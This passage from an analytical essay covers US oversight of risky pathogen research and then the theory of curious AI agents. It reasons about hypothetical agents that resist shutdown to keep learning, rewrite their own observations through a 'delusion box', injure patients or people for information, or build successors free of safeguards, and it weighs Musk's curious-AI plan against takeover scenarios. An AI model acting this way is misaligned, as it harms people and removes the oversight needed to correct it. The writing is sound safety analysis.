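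The American dual-use policies of the time did not cover the project, because horsepox was not on the list and the money was private. Under the 2026 policy, a federal agency would probably have to refuse a grant for such work, because reconstituting an extinct agent is the seventh outcome. But a company could still pay for the same work at a private American laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy only "strongly encourages" such a laboratory to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal money later.

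A university that receives federal life sciences funding must check all of its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder once a year. The ban still covers only research the government funds.

A footnote in the policy states that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation, and it leaves privately funded work to an interagency group. The Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that no overarching federal law set enforceable standards for laboratory safety. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold and transfer certain pathogens and toxins but does not list horsepox. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would create a new security board, but it would review only proposals for federal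 funding.

Funding gave NIH strong influence over recombinant DNA research in 1976. That influence is weaker if scientists can find another sponsor, and stricter rules give them more reason to look for one. Participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues studied feared that research would move to less regulated places, in the United States or abroad.

### Other countries and the WHO

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for work with many dangerous pathogens, regardless of who pays for it. That closes the funding gap but does not guarantee that anyone will recognise a hazard. Evans's group had told the authorities about the horsepox project, but a WHO advisory committee later suggested that those authorities might not have appreciated its significance. In the bird flu dispute, the Dutch government relied on export controls. The WHO cannot license or forbid experiments,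 but in 2022 it published a voluntary framework for governments, research institutions, funders and publishers on the responsible use of the life sciences. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) took the framework as a reminder that many countries still lacked both awareness of the problem and structures for dealing with it.

### Research done on a computer

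The 2026 policy generally does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer, even if its purpose is to design a new form of biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such a design.

There is a practical case for drawing the line there, since a design can't infect anyone and much of the software that could help produce a dangerous agent is also useful for developing vaccines. But the exemption fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy, which requires investigators to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks when they assess an experiment, and under which an information hazard can count as a serious consequence. A detailed design for a dangerous pathogen would be an information hazard even if nobody built it. Under the exemption, the ban first applies when someone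 decides to build the pathogen, and that person may not be the one who designed it, or may not need federal money.

OSTP is to convene a group of officials to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which warned that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. The article also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

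Most people who want to build an organism have to order the material, so screening orders can catch a dangerous design before it is built. NIH published guidance on a separate screening policy on November 13, 2026, which is also a condition of federal funding. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, by July 13, 2027, funding recipients must buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that follow the policy, and by October 11 they must do the same when buying machines to make it in their own laboratories.

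### Reactions

Bhattacharya defended the ban on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue. ASM replied that the definitions were broad and the penalties high, and that the ban would leave the country less prepared for infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries about future outbreaks.

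Segal's proposal would help prevent accidents caused by poor equipment or training. It would not resolve the concern of critics who think some pathogens are too dangerous to create even in a good laboratory. But the ban covers far more than experiments like those on bird flu. For example, it includes research on drug resistance, which doctors need to understand in many ordinary infections.

Lipsitch's view is the most telling because he has campaigned for tighter control of this research for more than a decade. He cautiously welcomed the executive order in 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. When the policy came out, he told Reardon that officials could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". If the definitions are that loose, the guidance and the review body's first decisions will matter more than the policy's text.

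### The deadlines of October and November 2026

The deadlines ran from July 20, which gave the agencies until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to publish guidance for research institutions. (The policy's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, or until January 2027, but a later section allows 120, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period.) It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline.

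The delay prolongs the suspension NIH imposed on some scientists' work in 2025, which ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged research as paused, more than a year after the order. Research institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own review entities.

NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards, rather than only recombinant DNA and similar material, and would remove some requirements for low-risk research. The public had until October 19 to comment.

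## The mathematical model of a knowledge-seeking agent

Rules for human researchers work partly because scientists have other things to lose, such as funding, reputation and health. A pure knowledge-seeker would have nothing to lose except the chance to learn more. Nobody could build the ideal form of such an agent, because it would need infinite computing power, but mathematicians have defined it precisely enough to prove some things about how it would behave. Researchers have also tested simplified versions in toy experiments.

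### The definition

The knowledge-seeking agent is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It gives shorter programs a higher starting probability (each extra bit of length halves it), updates these probabilities as observations come in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs a "teacher" to supply that reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) removed the teacher and gave the agent the goal of fully exploring its world.

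The first version worked properly only in worlds without chance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this. Their agent follows the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = E[ Σ w(ν | h′) × log₂( w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- π is a policy, a rule that picks each action given everything that has happened so far.
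- h is the history to date, meaning all the agent's actions and observations. h′ is the longer history after m more steps, where m is how far ahead the agent plans.
- ν (nu) is one possible world, and Σ adds up over all of them.
- w(ν | h) is the probability the agent gives to world ν after history h.
- E is the average over all the ways the next m steps could go under π, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

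The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's later beliefs from its present ones. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same and grows as the later beliefs differ more from the present ones. The agent can't know in advance which way its beliefs will change, because if it did, it would have changed them already. But it can estimate how much they will change.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an equivalent form, the expected drop in entropy, which is the agent's uncertainty measured in bits. The two forms are equal when averaged over all possible results, but they can differ for a single result because a surprise may leave the agent less certain than before. In either form, harm to anyone affects the value only through what the agent would observe and learn.

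### Why the first version mistakes noise for knowledge

The 2011 agent maximises a simpler quantity:

V(π) = E[ −log₂ ξ(e) ]

Here, e is what the agent observes over the next m steps, and ξ (xi) is the probability the agent assigned to those observations beforehand, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible. The agent values an observation more if it seemed less likely.

This works in a world without chance, because an agent that can't predict something there must be missing some fact about the world. Leike notes that the two definitions coincide in such a world. They differ when there is chance, as with a coin toss. Once both agents are certain that a coin is fair, the 2011 agent still earns one bit from every toss, forever, while the 2013 agent earns nothing because its beliefs about the world don't change. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser,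 2013), Orseau admitted that the earlier agent might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

### A harmless test and a harmful one

Suppose the 2013 agent is trying to find out why a treatment fails, and two explanations seem equally likely. It can run either a harmless test that is right 75% of the time or a test that is always right but injures a patient.

After the harmless test, the agent will believe one explanation with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The expected gain is

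0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

The harmful test leaves one explanation with probability 1, so it yields

1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

If only the next step counts, the agent chooses the harmful test. To change its choice, a designer would have to charge it more than 0.81 bits for the injury. (The 2011 agent would be indifferent between them. Both tests have two equally likely results, so it scores each at one bit. It would rather roll a die, which scores 2.58.)

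The harmless test looks better if the agent can repeat it and the errors are independent:

| Number of harmless tests | Expected gain in bits | Remaining advantage of the harmful test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the agent has 20 steps for this one question, avoiding the injury loses it only 0.03 bits of information, so even a small penalty for causing the injury makes it choose 20 harmless tests. Without a penalty, it still chooses the harmful test.

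A small penalty may also fail to deter the harmful test if the agent can change its plan. After ten harmless tests, there is about a 6% chance that the results will be evenly split, leaving the agent as uncertain as it was at the start. If it has one step left, the harmful test is again expected to yield 0.81 bits more than a harmless one. The same advantage returns if the agent has enough other questions to answer. For example, if it has 20 steps and could settle each of 19 other questions in one step, doing so leaves only one step for testing the treatment.

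Repeating a test does not correct an error that is the same every time. If an animal test misleads because ferrets differ from people, testing more ferrets will give the same wrong answer. A hundred such tests would still yield only 0.19 bits. Human researchers are also most tempted to run the dangerous experiment in this situation.

There is also no obvious way to convert an injury into bits. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), a framework for agents that both learn and pursue goals, calls the relative weight of the two the "degree of curiosity", and makes it high only when the agent lacks information relevant to a decision. That would rule out injuring someone to answer a useless question. But any fixed penalty for harm becomes too small once the answer yields enough information. If a test injures the patient and the penalty is 5 bits, the agent would not use it to decide between two equally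 likely explanations, which yields 1 bit, but would use it to pick out the right one of 1,024, which yields 10 bits, unless a harmless method yielded more than 5.

No gain in knowledge can outweigh a flat ban on injuring patients, but someone has to recognise in advance which tests would injure them. Under Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains without acting, people would choose the tests instead.

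### Traps

Orseau and his co-authors proved that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where its observations are the same whatever it does. The agent values changes in its beliefs, and in a trap, where it could predict everything perfectly, its beliefs would never change again.

This property protects the agent's ability to learn, and it protects people only when their survival and the agent's learning depend on the same thing. An agent on Earth would have a reason not to destroy the planet. But a chemical release that killed the neighbours and left the agent's cameras running would not be a trap, and the agent might learn a good deal from it. Being switched off would end the agent's learning, so the same property gives it a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off.

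The protection also weakens as the agent learns. Suppose the agent understands everything except one lever, which it thinks has a 10% chance of being a trap. Pulling the lever would settle the question and yield about 0.47 bits of information. The agent pulls it because it has nothing else left to learn.

According to Orseau and colleagues, the agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It can learn what a dangerous experiment would show without running it if safer observations answer the same question. But if only the dangerous experiment can distinguish two possible worlds, that question stays open while the agent answers the others, and the experiment eventually becomes the most informative action left.

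### The delusion box

A second result in the agent's favour concerns cheating. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with a hypothetical "delusion box", which sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite its own observations.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward. It does this, if not sooner, once it believes the box exists with a probability above 1 ÷ (2 − r), where r is the average reward it would otherwise expect. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a fixed goal uses the box to make the goal appear to have been reached, and an agent that values correct predictions uses it to show itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it already knows what it told the box to display. In the interview with Muehlhauser,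 Orseau suggested that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake in this way.

Ring and Orseau support this result with an argument rather than a full proof. The argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its world, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box "consistently". A box that displayed static could still hold the 2011 agent's attention.

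Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, an idea somewhat like Elon Musk's later proposal for a maximally curious AI. But they were judging whether each agent would do what its designers had specified, and the two-test example shows that an agent can do that and still injure a patient. The knowledge-seeking agent's resistance to the box may even make it more dangerous, because false inputs can't satisfy it and it has to keep investigating the real world.

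Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In that case, the reward-seeking agent behaves like one whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but it has to keep learning as well. They expected the threat of death to make the knowledge-seeking agent "somewhat more timorous".

### The theorem about curiosity and the cat

Most AI agents seek reward and explore only to find more of it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens to such agents if they explore thoroughly. They studied agents that are "asymptotically optimal" in every computable world, meaning that each eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is modest, because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it if it can do no better there.

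Their theorem assumes that in the real world no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever, an assumption called No Heaven. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or, from some point on, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer harm itself.

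For the proof, suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions 50 times with poor results and then gives it up. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever from the 51st attempt. To do well in every computable world, the agent therefore has to try again. The same reasoning applies after each further attempt, so the agent tries every sequence of actions infinitely often.

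The second step is simple multiplication. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.00004.

The event could also be the death of everyone in the building. The theorem then implies that either the agent eventually kills them or something permanently takes away its opportunities to do so.

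Much of the research on reward-seeking agents avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him not to know, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle the question.

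The theorem doesn't cover a pure knowledge-seeker, which doesn't seek reward. But it is still closely relevant, because two of the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents explore by temporarily following the policy of the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent. Cohen and his co-authors report that all three end up destroyed or incapacitated if destruction stays possible, even without the No Heaven assumption.

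The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will occur, and it assumes a very demanding guarantee, that the agent will do well in every computable world, which AIXI lacks. Cohen and his co-authors describe a simple agent of the same type that can choose a safe action worth 0.5 per step, or gamble on another that pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 per step from then on. At the start, a single try raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the gamble is still failing at step 100, another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops. It might miss large rewards that begin at step 101, but Cohen and his co-authors consider stopping reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

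### Leaving exploration to a mentor

One proposed remedy is an agent called Mentee, which does not explore on its own. When it expects to gain enough information from watching a mentor, who could be a human, it hands over control and the mentor chooses how to explore. The rest of the time, Mentee pursues reward according to what it already believes.

Mentee is proven to eventually do at least as well as its mentor, and to ask for help with a probability that falls to zero. The probability falls to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn.

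In simulations, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid where some squares dispensed rewards and others trapped the agent permanently, giving it a reward of −30 per step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than both its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

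Mentee's safety depends on the mentor's. A mentor who avoids traps but doesn't mind injuring patients would pass on that indifference. The agent can also cause a disaster while pursuing reward if it wrongly applies what it has learned to a new situation, and the proofs don't rule this out.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is made to believe a terrible reward of −L is possible, although the real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below.

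To see how strict this is, suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will get −L from now on. The best it can expect is

1 × (1 − p) + (−L) × p = 1 − (L + 1) × p

When L is 999, this reaches −1 at p = 0.002, so a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

Mentors also take over at random for exploration, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time, and that, if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never be the first to cause an event that a short computer program could recognise. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the program, so a catastrophe that takes a long description to define is much harder to guard against.

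The agent is uncomputable, like AIXI, so these results describe an ideal agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who took over afterwards might be powerless to stop it. They add that the guarantee applies to good and bad novelty alike, so the agent can't achieve any outcome beyond the mentors' abilities, even a good one.

That last restriction is a serious one for science, where the aim is usually to do something new. A knowledge-seeking agent is drawn to new situations because it expects to learn from them, and the Golden Handcuffs agent hands them over to its mentors for much the same reason. It could still do routine work between discoveries or analyse what its mentors found, but people would have to take the first step in each new line of research.

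### Curiosity rewards in practice

The 2011 agent's tendency to seek out static is a form of the noisy TV problem. The problem goes back to a curiosity reward Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, and researchers still test new methods against it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several rewards on a grid where half the cells show fixed patterns and half show static.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) tested curiosity rewards in the code-guessing game Mastermind. In a noisy version, one secretly chosen colour scrambled the feedback on any guess that contained it. An agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing in this version, while two other curiosity rewards still worked.

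In training language models, developers mostly use curiosity to stop a model from settling too early on one way of answering. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on mathematics problems and added a bonus for answers that the model itself found surprising. The total reward was

r + ω × min( |r| / κ, α × B )

where r is the reward for correctness, B is the surprise, α scales it, κ sets a cap, and ω usually shrinks during training. If κ were 4, for example, the bonus could never exceed a quarter of r (times ω). Without a cap, the model might learn to produce strange, poor answers just to collect the bonus. The method improved scores by about three points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

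Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this curiosity because the bonus measures the model's surprise at its own words, not at anything in the world. They are right by the 2013 definition. The surprise is closer to what the 2011 agent maximises, except that the model itself produces the output that surprises it.

Other recent bonuses are similarly limited. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards answers that differ from the others in the model's internal representation, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a version of that bonus with a weight of only 0.1. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for consulting textbooks, but only if its final answer is correct. The model therefore learns to look things up because doing so helps it answer correctly, which is instrumental knowledge seeking.

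*What You Think is What You See* (2026) is closer to curiosity about the world. It gives agents that work with images and text a bonus for errors in their predictions, in addition to the ordinary task reward. The problem was too little curiosity, because the prediction error vanished early in training, and so did the bonus. The paper calls this effect "curiosity drain".

The theory applies only loosely to today's language models. None of them considers every computable world, and none is guaranteed to do well in all of them, so the theorem about the cat does not predict that they will destroy themselves. Their curiosity bonuses are mostly small additions to a reward for something else, and a model solving mathematics problems has few chances to hurt anyone. The lesson of the two tests still applies, because it depends only on what the reward leaves out. If a system is rewarded for learning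 and not penalized for injuries, more training will not teach it to avoid injuries, except where they interfere with learning.

AutoDiscovery, one of the experimental systems that Amayuelas and colleagues describe, is already close to the 2013 definition. It records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and uses the change to decide what to investigate next. Its experiments only analyze datasets that people have supplied, so they can't injure a patient.

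## Elon Musk's proposal for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. He argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be safest if its purpose was to understand the universe.

### The argument of July 2023

On Fox News in April 2023, Musk promised a chatbot called "TruthGPT" and argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it (Fortune, 2023). He expanded on the idea on July 14, in a public audio discussion on Twitter about the new company. Shin (2023) reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* that Musk thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Musk said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than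 humanity.

Scott Alexander, who quotes Musk's remarks at length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), notes that Musk would have paused work on superintelligence if he had thought a pause was realistic, and that he called curiosity the best thing he could come up with. Musk preferred it to programming a morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to program, and because he feared that an AI taught to be good could easily flip into the opposite. The second worry is known as the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in the Super Mario games.

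### The best case for the proposal

Alexander criticizes the plan, but he makes the case against a fixed morality better than Musk did. People once saw nothing wrong with slavery. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their exact values, they might have ended moral progress for good. An AI whose only goal was to watch humanity would leave people free to keep changing their minds about morality.

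Human extinction would also permanently destroy information. An AI can't foresee every question it will want to ask, so it has a reason to preserve the only civilisation it knows of. In February 2026, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny increase in the number of robots and would never see how humans might have developed.

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had put forward a similar idea years earlier, said in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) that a billion times more sunlight is available in space than on Earth. An AI that spread through the solar system and left us our sunlight would therefore give up about a billionth of its energy. For that to be worthwhile, humanity would only have to be more interesting than whatever else the AI could do with that energy,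 not the most interesting thing in the universe.

But Schmidhuber thought AIs would be fascinated by people only "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation". He expected them to then become interested in one another and move away to where the resources are, so his optimism depends mostly on the AIs leaving.

### Being interesting is not being well treated

Alexander points out that scientists have learned a great deal from fruit flies, but that their research usually harms the flies. Musk compared a flourishing humanity with a lifeless planet, but a curious AI would have other options. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happens. The officials who ran the Tuskegee study were interested in their subjects because the men's syphilis was untreated.

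This objection holds whether or not Musk is right about how interesting people are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that an AI that found humans the most fascinating thing possible would probably treat them horribly (If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*). The point about the billionth of the sunlight does not answer the objection, because if leaving people on Earth takes almost none of an AI's resources, so does experimenting on them there.

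When Patel observed that humans are trying to understand the universe without expanding the chimpanzee population, Musk replied that we could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to give them protected zones. That is true, but people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, because their similarity to us makes them useful to experiment on. The people who created the reserves acted mostly out of concern for the chimpanzees rather than curiosity.

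Patel then asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for. Musk said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." This instruction would protect humans if it worked, but it is a moral instruction, and the original proposal was meant to make those unnecessary.

### How long the interest would last

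Alexander also expects a curious AI to get bored of human flourishing. He compares it to researchers who have sometimes built colonies of contented, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

The measure of information gain shows why this could happen. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a prosperous city will stay peaceful for the next year. By watching to see whether it does, the AI can expect to learn

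0.99 × log₂(1 / 0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

If a curious AI thinks a city is equally likely to stay peaceful or not during a famine, it can expect to gain one bit of information by causing one. The better the AI already understands how people live in good conditions, the more it stands to learn by harming them.

Musk answers that humanity keeps changing, so there will always be something new to see. This is probably right, and the AI is therefore unlikely to become completely bored. But a *maximally* curious AI would not be satisfied with a steady supply of new facts if it could get more by intervening. Alexander suspects that after a thousand years of studying people, it might find a planet of intelligent lizards more appealing.

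### Cheaper ways to learn

An AI might not need a living society to study humanity. Alexander suggests it could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and run simulations of everyone else. The simulations could be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity if that answered its questions. He predicts it would scan all humans first, which would save much of the information that Musk expects extinction to destroy.

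Yudkowsky had made a related argument to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. Schmidhuber wanted to give AI the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it observed, and he expected such an AI to value humans because they produce science and art. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky replied that the AI could instead build machines that turn a short "seed" into a long, complicated-looking output, and then reveal the seed.

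Suppose such a machine uses a seed of 100 binary digits to print a million more. Until the AI knows the seed, the output looks random and takes about a million bits to describe. Once it knows the seed, it can describe the output using only the seed and the short rule for expanding it. The AI has found a simple explanation that saves almost a million bits, and it can build another machine and do the same again. The usual solution to the noisy TV problem would not help, because this output becomes predictable all at once.

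Musk partly answered this when he told Patel that what matters is "not just scale, but also scope", meaning variety as well as quantity, and that a few more identical robots would be less interesting than humanity. Patel suggested that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Zvi (2026) raises the same possibility in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, and adds that Musk keeps comparing humanity with trivial alternatives, when a maximally curious AI would look for the best alternative.

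The disagreement depends on what else an AI could make from the same matter. If an AI with the whole solar system to use soon ran out of new things to build, it would gain little from the last billionth of that matter and might value a unique civilisation more. Yudkowsky and Soares think there would always be far more interesting uses for our matter and energy. Nobody can settle this now, but evolution seems unlikely to have produced the most interesting possible use of the Earth.

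Simulations weaken Musk's argument less than they seem to. A crude model of people contains only what its builder already understands, so it can't reveal the surprises that would make people worth studying. An AI that wanted those surprises would need real people or very faithful copies, and no one knows how hard such copies are to make. That gives the AI a reason to keep some people, but a few thousand might be enough.

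### What training might instil instead

Even if curiosity were safe, developers might fail to produce it. They train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity. It discovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. He then describes three goals that could explain this record:

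- It wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it can be certain of every fact about empty space.
- It is curious only about things that already exist. It might forbid people to have children, who would only make the world more complicated.
- It is drawn to complexity in the mathematical sense. Random noise is more complex than people, so it might replace people with noise.

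The first example depends on the difference between knowing everything and learning as much as possible. An AI whose goal is to have no unanswered questions can achieve it by simplifying the world. Zvi makes the same point about Musk's claim that a curious AI would want to find out where humanity will go, since the easiest answer to confirm is "nowhere". The 2013 version of the formal knowledge-seeking agent would not make this mistake, because destroying a planet does not reveal how it would have developed. But a reward for curious-looking behaviour can't specify the difference between the two goals exactly, as a mathematical definition can.

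Alexander accepts that every AI company has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it worse. Companies can practise on obedient AI now, because customers want AI that follows orders, but it is unclear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. Researchers also hope to ask slightly superhuman AI to help work out how to control its successors, and a curious AI might prefer to study insects. More speculatively, he suspects that near misses are unusually bad when the goal is curiosity, because several of them involve vivisection.

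### Whose curiosity?

Musk's doubt about whose morality to program also applies to his own plan. People are not equally curious about all facts. Most would rather hear what a friend said about them than count the grains in a bag of sand, although counting might yield more bits of information. To build an AI that is interested in humanity, and in the right things about it, developers have to choose among human preferences, as they would when programming a morality. Alexander thinks Musk wants to avoid becoming a dictator but would still be choosing the AI's goal, and would be unable to reverse that choice.

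The Waluigi effect is also a weak reason to prefer curiosity. Alexander saw little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and it refused when he tried to get it to praise Hitler. If the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip and prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

Alexander's own advice was to first build AI that follows orders. If Musk ordered such an AI to be maximally curious and it began cutting people up, he could tell it to stop. Much later, people might ask an AI to act morally, as human literature understands the word and as they would understand it if they were wiser. Alexander thinks this would avoid freezing the values of one time and place, but that anyone who tried it now would get it wrong.

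Musk would probably reply that the order to stop won't work. He told Patel that it would be foolish to expect humans to control AI once there is a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence. If he is right, the AI's goals at that point matter far more than its earlier obedience. But getting those goals right then becomes more important, and an obedient stage would at least give people time to test them.

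### An advanced AI may not be curious at all

Alexander and Musk both consider what a curious superintelligence would do, but in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious at all, since it could calculate what information is worth. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare adding curiosity to such a mind with taking a pill that makes a person love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they need to get in, and someone who enjoyed it too much might never drive to the shops.

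They illustrate the result with an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It doesn't know which cheesecake is best, so it spends a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible kind. When it expects almost no improvement from further experiments, it stops and turns the remaining galaxies into cheesecake made with the best recipe it has found. It never gets bored, because boredom would not produce better cheesecake.

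An AI like this would be less dangerous than a curious one in one respect, because it would not hurt people just to satisfy its curiosity. But it also would not keep people alive because they are interesting, which is the only protection Musk's argument offers. Once it had learned what it needed from humanity, it would have no reason to preserve us unless its other goals included our welfare. It might also do a great deal of harm before then, since even the billionth of its resources that the cheesecake AI spends on research amounts to a whole galaxy.

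Musk can reply that he wants developers to build curiosity in and never expected it to appear by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might then replace the drive with a more efficient calculation, but their own reasoning implies that this would happen only in some cases. In the same essay, they explain why an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness: it could foresee that the change would lead to fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery above everything else should refuse to give up curiosity for the same reason. It would replace the drive only if curiosity were one of several motives and got in the way of the others.

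Their more serious objection to Musk, which Alexander shares, is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they want. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), they add that an AI that did care about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that the book's whole case relies on analogies and stories where it needs evidence. The cheesecake example is such a story, and it shows that an AI could explore without being curious, but not that real systems will turn out that way. This criticism does little to support Musk, though, since his prediction that a superintelligence would spare us because we are interesting has no more evidence behind it.

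### Defenders and later versions

Few people besides Musk have defended the claim that curiosity would protect humanity. Most of his supporters defend truth-seeking instead. A truthful AI reports what it believes and tries to believe what is true, but it may have no wish to find out anything new. A curious AI wants to find things out and could lie to people to do so. In December 2026, *Speak of "Safety", but Mean "Control"* (Huffman, 2026) quoted a social media post that praised Musk's call for truth-seeking AI because it would help cure cancer and expose political lies. The post also admitted that there is no way to guarantee that an AI seeks the truth, and called for companies to publish their training methods. Its arguments are reasons to want honest chatbots, but they have no bearing on how a superintelligence would treat humanity.

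Musk has also come to emphasize truth. In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, Marcus quotes him as calling such adherence "the only way to build safe AI". In the February 2026 interview, Musk argued that an AI has to be curious to understand the universe, and that it also has to be truth-seeking, because a deluded AI would only think it understood. He feared that an AI trained to say things it doesn't believe could "go insane and do terrible things".

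Patel replied that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had made real discoveries, so an AI could be scrupulous about physics and still serve terrible ends. Musk said that those scientists were trapped in systems they couldn't escape. That may excuse some of them, but it doesn't answer Patel's point, since seeking the truth did not stop them from building weapons. When Patel pressed him on why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk said, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," and added that trying was better than not trying.

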